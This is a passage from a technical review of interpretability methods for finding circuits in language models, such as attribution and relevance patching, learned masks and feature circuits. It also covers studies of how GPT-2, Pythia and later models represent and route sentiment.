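Relevance patching (RelP) changes the backward pass instead of adding more of them. For the prompt in question, it treats each nonlinear step in the model as multiplication by a fixed number. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the rules for Llama 3.1. Attention weights stay at their current values, as does the scale by which the model normalises each vector. The activation function x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, becomes x times the current value of σ(x). Where the model multiplies two signals, the method halves the gradient. The score of a part with value v is then

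RelP(v) = (v_clean − v_corrupted) × ∂m/∂v

where m is the logit difference and the derivative comes from the simplified model. To see why this can help, take x = −1.28, where the slope of x·σ(x) is about 0. An ordinary gradient would assign the input almost no influence, but σ(−1.28) is about 0.22, so RelP still assigns it some.

*RelP* (2025) compares its method with attribution patching on the two-name task in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. RelP's results are closer to those of exact patching, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Nanda had already found attribution patching unreliable for the residual stream, where a patch changes a large part of the model's state.

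Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the remaining error comes from. Let M be the output measure, **a** the value of a component and **δ** the change that patching makes to it. Then

true effect = M(**a** + **δ**) − M(**a**) = ∇M·**δ** + ½ **δ**ᵀH**δ** + remainder

Attribution patching computes only the first-order term, ∇M·**δ**. The next term uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure how the slope changes along the patch.

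Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of the relevant curvature comes from the part of the network after the patch. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based on the local value produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang instead compute the second term for the whole network, which takes one additional backward pass.

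A single correction fails when the change is large. In the saturation example it still gives 0, because both the slope and the curvature are 0 at x = 2. Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². The table gives the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects.

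| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Two names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Two names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The improvement is large for the name task in two of the models but small for factual recall, so the method doesn't make gradient estimates reliable in general. Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the original estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its warning score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Correcting only the components with high warning scores achieved 97% of the full improvement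 with 28% of the computation.

These tests concern single components. Scoring each head more accurately doesn't show how heads act together, so Zhang and Wang's method doesn't replace a faithfulness test of the whole circuit.

### Keeping token positions apart

EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. In "The heroine went home because", an edge may matter only at "heroine" or only at "because", and the sum can hide this. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that summing goes wrong. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0, so the search discards it. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two positions, even though its largest effect is greater.

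On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while changing only the data sample replaced 3.9%.

One method scores each edge separately at each token position. It also adds edges between positions to represent what an attention head takes from earlier tokens. On the Greater-Than task, its circuits were similarly faithful with far fewer edges.

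Prompts of different lengths need an extra step, since the fourth token may be a noun in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and then combine scores by span. Circuits found using a language model's labels were about as faithful as those found using human labels.

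### From a ranking to a circuit

The highest-scoring edges in a ranked list may not connect to form a circuit. If a component is in the circuit but none of its incoming edges are, it receives only corrupted values and contributes nothing. Removing such components and their edges can leave very little. On verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

Hanna and colleagues avoid some of these gaps by building the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step, they consider all edges that lead into the circuit so far and add the one with the highest absolute score, together with the component it comes from. They stop when the circuit has n edges. Every component then has a path to the output, but some may still lack a path from the input and have to be removed.

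The next step is to choose n. Researchers build circuits of increasing size, test the faithfulness of each and keep the smallest that reaches a target such as 80% or 85%. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible sizes after each test. This is fast, but it can miss the smallest circuit if adding edges sometimes lowers faithfulness, for instance because a new edge pushes the model towards the wrong word.

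The scores themselves also depend on the prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry whose developers noticed that some edges receive a positive EAP-IG score on one sample and a negative score on another. So they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose sign wasn't consistent.

### Learned masks

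EAP and its variants score each edge separately, whereas a learned mask evaluates all parts of the model together. Each part i has a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a mixture of its clean and corrupted values:

**h**_i = m_i **h**_clean + (1 − m_i) **h**_corrupted

Gradient descent adjusts the mask while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards the circuit for behaving like the full model and penalises every part that remains active. At the end, the method sets each mask value to 0 or 1.

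Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. Their loss is

L = (1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σ L₀(m_i)

L_faith is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, and L_task penalises the circuit unless it scores the right word above the wrong one by a set margin. The last term approximates the number of parts still active, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that number.

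In one of their tests, GPT-2 chooses between "he" and "she" after prompts like "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't". Their method removed 77.8% of the attention heads and 75% of the MLP blocks, and the remaining circuit still chose the expected pronoun 98.4% of the time. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges, removed 72.2% of the heads and no MLP blocks, with an accuracy of 98.8%. However, the smaller circuit differed more from the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.34 compared with 0.07 for Edge Pruning, so it preserved the choice of pronoun better than the model's other predictions.

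Unlike scoring edges, training a mask with enough freedom might produce a combination of parts that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. Haider and colleagues use corrupted prompts instead of zeros or averages partly for this reason. Their task term may still encourage this, since it rewards right answers even where the full model would be wrong.

### How the methods compare

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, tests each method at many circuit sizes, so that the choice of cut-off doesn't affect the ranking. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion k of the model's edges, its two scores are

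CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD (circuit–model distance) measures how far a circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 1.2, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. In both scores, circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range of sizes, although most researchers want circuits this small.

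EAP-IG performed best on average in the original comparison. Arad and colleagues then reported results from the 2025 competition, in which three teams submitted eight methods. The table shows scores for the two-name task, and the CMD of exact patching comes from Mueller and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
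| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Combination of EAP variants and a learned mask | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG with only sign-consistent edges | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did badly on Qwen even though it measures the effect of each edge directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had to use fewer prompts for it, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many change together. Filtering by sign did worse than ordinary EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

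In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) has the newest comparison, between its own method, JuntaLearner, and another recent method, Matryoshka Attribution. On MIB's public test data, Matryoshka Attribution has the higher CPR and JuntaLearner has the better CMD. Most of the difference in CPR comes from circuits with a faithfulness above 1, which perform the task better than the model does. The CMD result is more relevant for explaining how a model behaves.

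MIB's circuit tests cover names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They don't include sentiment or gender agreement, so the ranking may differ for those tasks.

### Searching over features

An attention head or MLP block can do several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them may be faithful but hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders offer smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

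**x** = Σ f_i(**x**) **v**_i + **b** + **ε**(**x**)

Each direction **v**_i is a feature, and f_i(**x**) is its strength, which is 0 for most features on any given input. The vector **b** is constant, and the error **ε** is the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Transcoders, a related tool, learn to compute an MLP block's output from its input through a similar set of features.

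In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues treated the features and error terms as the nodes of the graph and scored them with integrated gradients. They tested this on number agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model must choose, for example, between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of what they called neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it.

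Marks and colleagues also examined one small circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that modifies the subject. Together they carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. This circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it is readable but leaves out most of the mechanism.

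The error terms are another limitation. They account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A feature circuit may therefore depend on information that no feature represents.

Features can still be useful for changing what a model does. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in data where gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could not learn from the data which of the two to use. Their technique, SHIFT, finds the features that influence the classifier. A person then picks out those unrelated to the task, and these are ablated. Here the person chose features related to gender. The table shows results on balanced data, where a gender score of 50% means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender.

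| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers matching gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons removed instead of features | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

The groups are the men and women in each profession. SHIFT needs no balanced training data, but it needs features that a person can recognise as being about gender. The test measures only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether removing these features would harm a language model's normal use of gendered words.

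### Circuits of single neurons

The poor results for neurons are partly due to how Marks and colleagues defined them. An MLP block expands its input into a large set of values, applies a nonlinear function to each one and compresses the result into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues counted each number in this final vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just before the compression, which made circuits for number agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

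They attribute this to the nonlinear function acting on each of these inner values separately, which makes the model more likely to use them for distinct purposes. Nothing similar applies to the numbers in the output vector, where a property can spread across many positions.

Circuit size also depended on the search method. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP eliminated this difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task.

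Neurons have practical advantages over learned features, since they need no extra training and leave no error term. A separate MIB test, on finding where a model represents a given variable, also supports using neurons, because sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation. DAS did best in that test.

A circuit of 200 neurons is only part of the mechanism, because the test ablates only MLP neurons and the attention heads continue to move information between positions. A small circuit may also be hard to interpret, though Arora and colleagues give one example that is easy to follow. When Llama has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represent the step from city to state, and changing their values changes the answer.

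## The sentiment circuit in GPT-2 small and Pythia

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues traced a sentiment circuit by hand, using path patching instead of an automated search, and later work on sentiment circuits builds on theirs. They studied GPT-2 small and models from the open Pythia family with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They first looked for how a model represents sentiment, and then for the attention heads that use that representation.

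### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues split the 85 adjectives in their film-review template into 55 for finding the sentiment direction (including "delightful" and "dreadful") and 30 for testing. At every layer, they fitted a direction to the residual stream at the adjective, using DAS and the four simpler methods described earlier (difference of means, logistic regression, K-means and PCA). They did not use the verbs for fitting, so "enjoyed" and "hated" provided another test.

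If the model represents sentiment along one direction, the five methods should find roughly the same one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarity between pairs of methods ranged from 0.73 (DAS and K-means) to 0.99 (logistic regression and difference of means). A random direction scored no more than 0.02 against any of the five. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy estimates of a single direction. A similarity of 0.73 is far above chance, but it still leaves an angle of about 43 degrees.

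The direction also tracks sentiment in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues measured each token's position along it in a large collection of web pages, and had GPT-4 label samples of those tokens as positive, neutral or negative. Among the most extreme 0.1% at either end, the sign of the token's position matched GPT-4's label for 78% of tokens when the direction was found with K-means, and 89% when it was found with logistic regression. Tokens in the middle were mostly neutral. People made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels.

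In GPT-2 small, the sentiment direction reflects context as well as the pleasantness of individual words. In "Don't doubt it", for example, the value for "doubt" changes as the word passes through the layers. Across 27 examples of negation, the value along the direction found by K-means changed sign between the 1st and 10th layers in 96% of cases. The rate was 100% for logistic regression and 78% for PCA.

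Tigges and colleagues did not trace the parts responsible for this reversal. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, later patched the same model one layer at a time. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effect in the first four layers, whereas adding or removing "not" had its strongest effect in the last layer. The last layer may not compute the negation itself, because a patch there also carries over what earlier layers have computed.

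### Patching the direction

None of this shows that the model uses the direction to choose its answer. In one test, Tigges and colleagues added multiples of the direction to the residual stream while GPT-2 small continued a glowing film review. The continuations became more negative as the added vector did, and stayed largely coherent. The researchers were wary of this result because adding a large vector can push activations outside their normal range.

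Directional patching avoids very large changes by inserting a value from a real prompt. The earlier results for this method came from the film template, and real reviews are a harder test. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled the sentiment of every phrase. Tigges and colleagues took phrases from its test portion, dropped the 17% that Pythia-1.4b misclassified, and matched phrases of equal length to make 460 pairs. They ended each prompt with "Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative".

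They reused the directions fitted on the template's adjectives. The table shows how often patching reversed the answer at each method's best layer.

| Direction | Film template | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
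| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The DAS result is impressive, given that DAS learned from a few dozen adjectives in one sentence frame and the patch changed a single layer. The simpler methods did much worse on the Treebank, although they had found similar directions in GPT-2 small. DAS trains on the model's output, which may help it find the direction that later layers use but also creates the risk that Makelov and colleagues described. The simpler methods still beat the random direction by a factor of at least 20, so it is safer to say that the sentiment direction affects the classification of real reviews than to take 53.5% as a precise measure of its share.

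Directions from intermediate layers transferred best to the Treebank. Tigges and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model represents sentiment more abstractly there than in its first layers, where individual words dominate. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) similarly reports that the difference between positive and negative text is clearest in the middle layers of the newer LLaMA models.

### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

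To find the circuit, Tigges and colleagues returned to the film template, which ends "Conclusion: This movie is". They measured the model's answer with five positive words, such as "great", and five negative ones, such as "terrible":

logit difference = (1/5) Σ [logit(positive word i) − logit(negative word i)]

They worked backwards from the logits:

1. **Find the heads that act directly on the answer.** Path patching to the logits identified four heads that each changed the logit difference by at least 5%. They are 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.
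2. **See where those heads attend.** Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend from the last word to the adjective and verb. Head 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie", just before the last word. Head 9.2 attends to that word and to the adjective.
3. **Find what feeds them.** The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so some earlier component must have put it there. Path patching with 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers led to heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and verb. Patching them through those receivers shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%.
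4. **Lower the threshold.** This added three heads that do the same jobs with smaller effects: 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9.

The result is a circuit of 9 of the model's 144 attention heads.

| Job | Heads | Attend from | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store sentiment | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Second "movie" | Adjective and verb |
| Read the stored sentiment | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10 | Last word | Second "movie" (9.2 also attends to the adjective) |
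| Read the original words | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Last word | Adjective and verb |

Sentiment reaches the last word by two routes. Some heads read it directly from "horrible" and "hated", and others read it from "movie", where earlier heads have collected it. Every head can attend to any earlier word, so a simpler circuit with only the direct route would have been a reasonable guess.

To connect the circuit to the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues then patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb, first along that direction only and then along all directions. Patching along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3% of answers and moved the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching along all directions reversed 97% and moved it by 75%. A 75% shift can reverse nearly every answer because a 50% shift is enough to remove the preference.

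By logit difference, the single direction accounts for about 73% of the circuit's effect (54.8/75). The rest could come from other information about the adjective and verb, or from an imperfect estimate of the direction. The circuit's 75% effect is roughly comparable to a faithfulness of 0.75, slightly below the 0.80 or 0.85 that later researchers require.

The task is slightly easier than it appears because all ten answer words are also among the adjectives. After a review that calls a film "terrible", a model could answer correctly by repeating the word. The tests of the direction avoid this problem because none of the 30 held-out adjectives is an answer word.

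### Sentiment stored at neutral words

Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization motif" for the way the model collects sentiment at "movie". The model gathers information about something at a later, neutral token and reads it from there, instead of always reading it from the original words. They cite earlier work on gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small that found similar storage.

The film template gives a model little reason to do this because it contains only one opinion, so they wrote stories about two people with opposite attitudes. In one, John "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while Mary loves parties and joins them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story ends "John feels very". The answer should be "nervous" for John and "excited" for Mary. Each story contains as many positive words as negative ones, so the model can't answer by adding them up and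 has to connect each attitude with the right person. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model they found that could do it.

Tigges and colleagues identified five heads with a large effect on the answer. From the last word, these heads attend most to the repeated name ("John") and to "feels", neither of which reveals John's attitude. At those two positions, the important heads attend most to the comma after "John hates parties". Sentiment seems to move from the phrase to the comma, then to the name or "feels", and finally to the last word. Three of the five heads work at two stages, attending from the name and "feels" to the comma, and from the last word to the name and "feels". Tigges and colleagues did not trace the whole circuit or establish how sentiment reaches the comma.

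Attention to a comma doesn't prove that the comma carries anything useful. To test this, they patched values from a story in which the attitudes were reversed. They kept the attention patterns fixed, because otherwise the model could respond to a patched comma by attending elsewhere. The logit difference changed as follows:

- **The whole phrase, including the comma:** −75%
- **The words before the comma, with the comma unchanged:** −38%
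- **The commas alone:** −37%

A comma therefore contributed about as much as all the words before it, and the two effects add up to the effect of the whole phrase. The second test held the commas at their original values. Without it, changing "hates" to "loves" would also have changed the information stored at the comma, and the whole effect would have appeared to come from the words.

Some heads responded mainly when the phrases changed and others mainly when the commas changed, though one responded strongly to both. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that reading stored sentiment is a partly separate ability. A head that attended to anything with strong sentiment would respond to changes in both the phrases and the commas.

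The stored copy also mattered more as the original words became more distant. To test this, the researchers ended each statement of an attitude with a period and followed it with irrelevant text, for instance about the person's hat. They patched the periods and the phrases before them separately, then divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each attitude | Effect of periods ÷ effect of phrases |
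|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

At a distance of 22 tokens, the period had 15% more influence than the phrase it ended. This suggests that storing information at periods could matter more in long texts, where the relevant words may be thousands of tokens back. But the ratio of the period's influence to the phrase's can rise because periods matter more or because phrases matter less, and 22 tokens is still a short distance. Tigges and colleagues call these results only a first step.

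### Commas in real reviews

The stories place each comma directly after a statement of someone's attitude, which makes the comma a convenient place to store that information. Commas in real reviews are placed less regularly, so Tigges and colleagues returned to the Treebank with Pythia-2.8b. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%.

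They then removed the DAS sentiment direction from every token at every layer, and accuracy fell by 38 percentage points, to 62%. Removing it only at commas cost 18 points. To express these losses as shares of what the model can do, they allowed for guessing, which gets half the answers right when there are two options. The model's accuracy was thus 50 points above chance, and the share it lost was

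share lost = fall in accuracy / (100 − 50)

This gives 38/50, or 76%, for all tokens, and 18/50, or 36%, for commas alone.

| What they removed | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at all tokens | 71% | 62% | 76% |
| Sentiment direction at commas | 18% | 82% | 36% |
| Whole activation at commas, replaced by its average | 17% | 81% | 38% |
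| Random directions at all tokens | Under 1% | Over 99% | Under 2% |

The random directions are an important control because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall. Their small effect shows that removing an arbitrary direction does little damage. Replacing the whole activation at commas did hardly any more damage than removing the sentiment direction, so most of the information the model uses from commas in this task seems to be sentiment.

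Tigges and colleagues report that commas account for nearly half of the direction's effect, based on the drop in accuracy (18/38, or 47%). Measured by logit difference, the share is only about a quarter (18/71). The shares differ because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does, and a modest drop in logit difference can change the answer in reviews where the model barely preferred the right word. The losses at different positions also needn't sum to the total, because the model may be able to get the same information from more than one position. Both estimates are reasonable, and on either one, commas matter far more than their lack of meaning would suggest.

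Researchers have since tested whether models store information at punctuation in other tasks. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set activations to zero, either at the periods and question mark or everywhere else. In GPT-2, the punctuation tokens were both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. The same was true of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and no layers in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

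Part of the GPT-2 result has a simpler explanation. The question mark ends the prompt, so its activation in the final layers has to contain the answer. In a more informative test, Chauhan and colleagues copied the activation at the first period from one prompt into another, then asked about the fact that came before that period in the source prompt. At layer 4, DeepSeek answered according to the copied fact about 60% of the time, and the effect on GPT-2 also peaked at that layer. The copying had little effect on Gemma. Some models thus use periods to store facts as well as sentiment, but not all models do.

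Other evidence is less direct. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and function words from prompts lowers accuracy, especially when the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. But deletion also makes a text harder to understand, so the drop may not come from losing information stored in the deleted tokens. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* finds that the last token isn't consistently the best place to detect sentiment. This is compatible with storage at other tokens, but the evidence is only correlational.

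### What the circuit leaves out

The nine-head circuit contains no MLP blocks because Tigges and colleagues focused almost entirely on attention heads. They did find MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that write strongly along the sentiment direction and respond to recognisable patterns. One responds to "but" after "not bad", and another to negative words after contractions such as "didn't".

They traced a third neuron a little further. It responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in the recommendation "I would not hesitate". In layer 1, a head attends from "hesitate" to the word before it if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". A neuron in layer 2 then responds to "hesitate" only after "always", which helps determine whether the third neuron activates. Such examples suggest that MLP blocks help determine what a negated word means before the attention heads move its sentiment. But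 the examples are anecdotal, and the film template contains no negation that would have brought these neurons into the circuit.

The attention heads don't account for everything on the template either. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed some of the circuitry, perhaps because the model spreads the computation over many components or because other heads compensate for a patched one. The count of nine heads also depends on the threshold they chose. The 5% threshold gave four heads with a direct effect, and a lower one might have added more. For some of the experiments on the party stories that needed more computation, they used only the first 16 prompts.

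The Treebank results exclude reviews the model misjudged. This makes sense when the aim is to explain how the model gets answers right, but the excluded reviews may include many with irony or mixed opinions, which a single positive or negative value would be least adequate to describe.

Tigges and colleagues also ask whether they found one sentiment direction or an average of several more specific ones. DAS did worse on the Treebank with two or three dimensions than with one, which seems to favour a single direction, but all the versions were trained on the same film adjectives. Extra dimensions could capture little more from that data, and they made it easier for DAS to overfit. A model could still have separate directions for, say, moral approval and enjoyment that happen to coincide in film reviews.

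It's less important whether the model has one direction running from negative to positive or a separate direction for each. Suppose **x** marks words that carry any sentiment, good or bad, and **y** runs from negative to positive. The positive and negative directions are then

**p** = **x** + **y** and **n** = **x** − **y**

and **y** can be recovered as (**p** − **n**)/2. Both descriptions cover the same plane, and Tigges and colleagues did find a direction that marks words with sentiment of either kind, so they consider the distinction ill-defined.

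More recent work supports the idea that emotion has further dimensions. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features for 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words associated with emotion, and found that they were organised by valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The sentiment direction corresponds to valence. The film-review and party-story tasks both require a choice between a pleasant and an unpleasant word, so neither could have shown how a model represents the difference between contentment and excitement.

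## Sentiment in later models: prompts, negation and shortcuts

The nine-head circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes one simple kind of film review. Later researchers made the task harder by rewording the instruction, asking for the opposite sentiment, or adding negation or a misleading name. In several experiments, the model has the information it needs, but other influences on the answer outweigh that information.

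### Rewording the prompt

A model may classify the same review differently when the instruction changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, use sparse autoencoders to identify a circuit of features behind sentiment predictions. They find that the model encodes sentiment consistently across prompts, but some prompts activate the circuit less than others. They suggest that this "task activation failure" may explain why a prompt's wording affects the predictions so much.

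To make prompts work better, they amplify the circuit's features while the model runs, without retraining it. This consistently improved results across datasets, prompt templates and languages, which supports the idea that the features affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that prompts fail because they don't activate the circuit enough, since amplification might help simply by strengthening the sentiment signal. If weak activation is the cause, the prompts that activate the circuit least should gain the most.

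### Rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment

Some prompts require a model to produce the opposite of a sentiment expressed earlier in the text. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) used prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The next word should be "bad" or something similar, so the model has to combine the label "Negative" with the earlier word "good".

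They first measured how far each part of the model pushes directly towards the right word. If **x** is the part's output, the measure is

**x** · (**u**_bad − **u**_good)

where **u**_bad and **u**_good are the vectors that the model uses to compute the two words' logits. This leaves out any effect that a part has through later components. In GPT-2, MLP blocks mostly pushed towards "bad" and attention layers mostly towards "good", with some exceptions among the heads:

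| Head | Main word it attends to from the last position | Share of attention | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | "Negative" | 57% | "bad" |
| 9.7 | "good" | 30% | "bad" |
| 10.1 | "good" | 54% | "good" |

Head 10.4 behaves like 10.1, and 10.7 behaves like 9.7. Three of these five heads (7.5, 10.1 and 10.4) also belong to the circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced. In that circuit, 10.1 and 10.4 carried sentiment from the adjective and verb to the last word, and head 7.5 collected sentiment at the word "movie". Heads 10.1 and 10.4 seem to do the same here, although carrying sentiment now favours the wrong answer. Head 7.5 instead carries information from the label.

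Nguyen and colleagues describe heads 10.1 and 10.4 as preserving the input's sentiment. As a check, they added "not" to the end of the prompt, which makes "good" the right answer again. The heads' effects mostly reversed, and 10.1 now helped. However, a head that just copied the word "good" would produce both results, because "good", the wrong answer in the first task, appears in the prompt. Measuring the logit of another positive word, such as "great", would distinguish between the two explanations.

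The circuit that changes the sentiment was traced using transcoder features. At the label, the first MLP block has a feature for negative words. Head 7.5 passes this information on and strongly influences the MLP blocks in layers 8 and 9 at the last position. Head 10.7 contributes information about the original adjective. Attention heads seem to play a larger role in changing the sentiment in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, while the heads that preserve the original word follow a similar pattern in all three models.

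The researchers then multiplied what a head takes from one word by a factor α. Amplifying what head 7.5 takes from "Negative" made the right answer more likely, and so did reversing what head 10.1 takes from "good" with a negative α. Changing either head the other way made the answer worse. Making both helpful changes at once worked no better than amplifying 7.5 alone, so the two heads' effects aren't additive.

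In a more realistic test, GPT-2 had to rewrite whole sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Amplifying head 7.5 raised the share of rewrites that changed a classifier's label from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10%. This is strong evidence that the head can control the sentiment of the output. It is weaker evidence of how much GPT-2 normally relies on the head, because the researchers tried amplification factors of up to 1,024. They warn that the intervention may have unintended side effects.

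### Which layers process sentiment

Hatua tested a common view that early layers detect sentiment words and middle layers adjust their sentiment for context. Hatua trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's final layer and measured how patching changed the classifier's output, rather than how it changed next-word logits. The classifier was 95% accurate on held-out examples.

The results supported the first half of this account. Patching had a larger effect at sentiment words than at other words. In the first four layers, the effect of a sentiment word also varied little with the surrounding sentence (average variability 0.038, compared with 0.356 in later layers).

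The second half did worse. Hatua used 8,000 sentence pairs involving negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other kinds of context, and rejected three hypotheses:

- **Context has its strongest effect in the middle layers.** Every kind of context peaked either in the first three layers or in the last one.
- **Different kinds of context use different layers.** For 87% of them, the three most important layers were the last three. The clearest exception was genre, as when "haunting" describes a horror film or a romantic comedy, which peaked in the third layer.
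- **The effects are spread across the model.** The last four layers accounted for 46% of the total effect, the middle four for 39% and the first four for 15%.

The third rejection is the least convincing, because the middle layers contributed almost as much as the last ones. The paper also states this hypothesis inconsistently, once as a prediction that the effects are concentrated and once as the opposite. It counts 14 kinds of context in one place and 15 in another, so the percentages are approximate.

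The peaks are also hard to read as the places where GPT-2 processes context because they seem to depend on how the patching is done. Plain word swaps in the second dataset, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", peaked in the last layer, but the same kind of change peaked early in the first experiment. The first experiment patched only the sentiment word, and a late patch there has little effect if attention heads have already copied the information elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues found heads that store sentiment in the seventh and eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers, so the middle layers do matter for at least one task.

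In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) claims that models process bad news in earlier layers than good news. Each set of prompts had good, bad and neutral versions, such as being accepted to a PhD program, being rejected, and receiving an email about it. Venkatesh used patching to copy activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and scored the result as the average log-probability of words like "congratulations" minus that of a second group of words.

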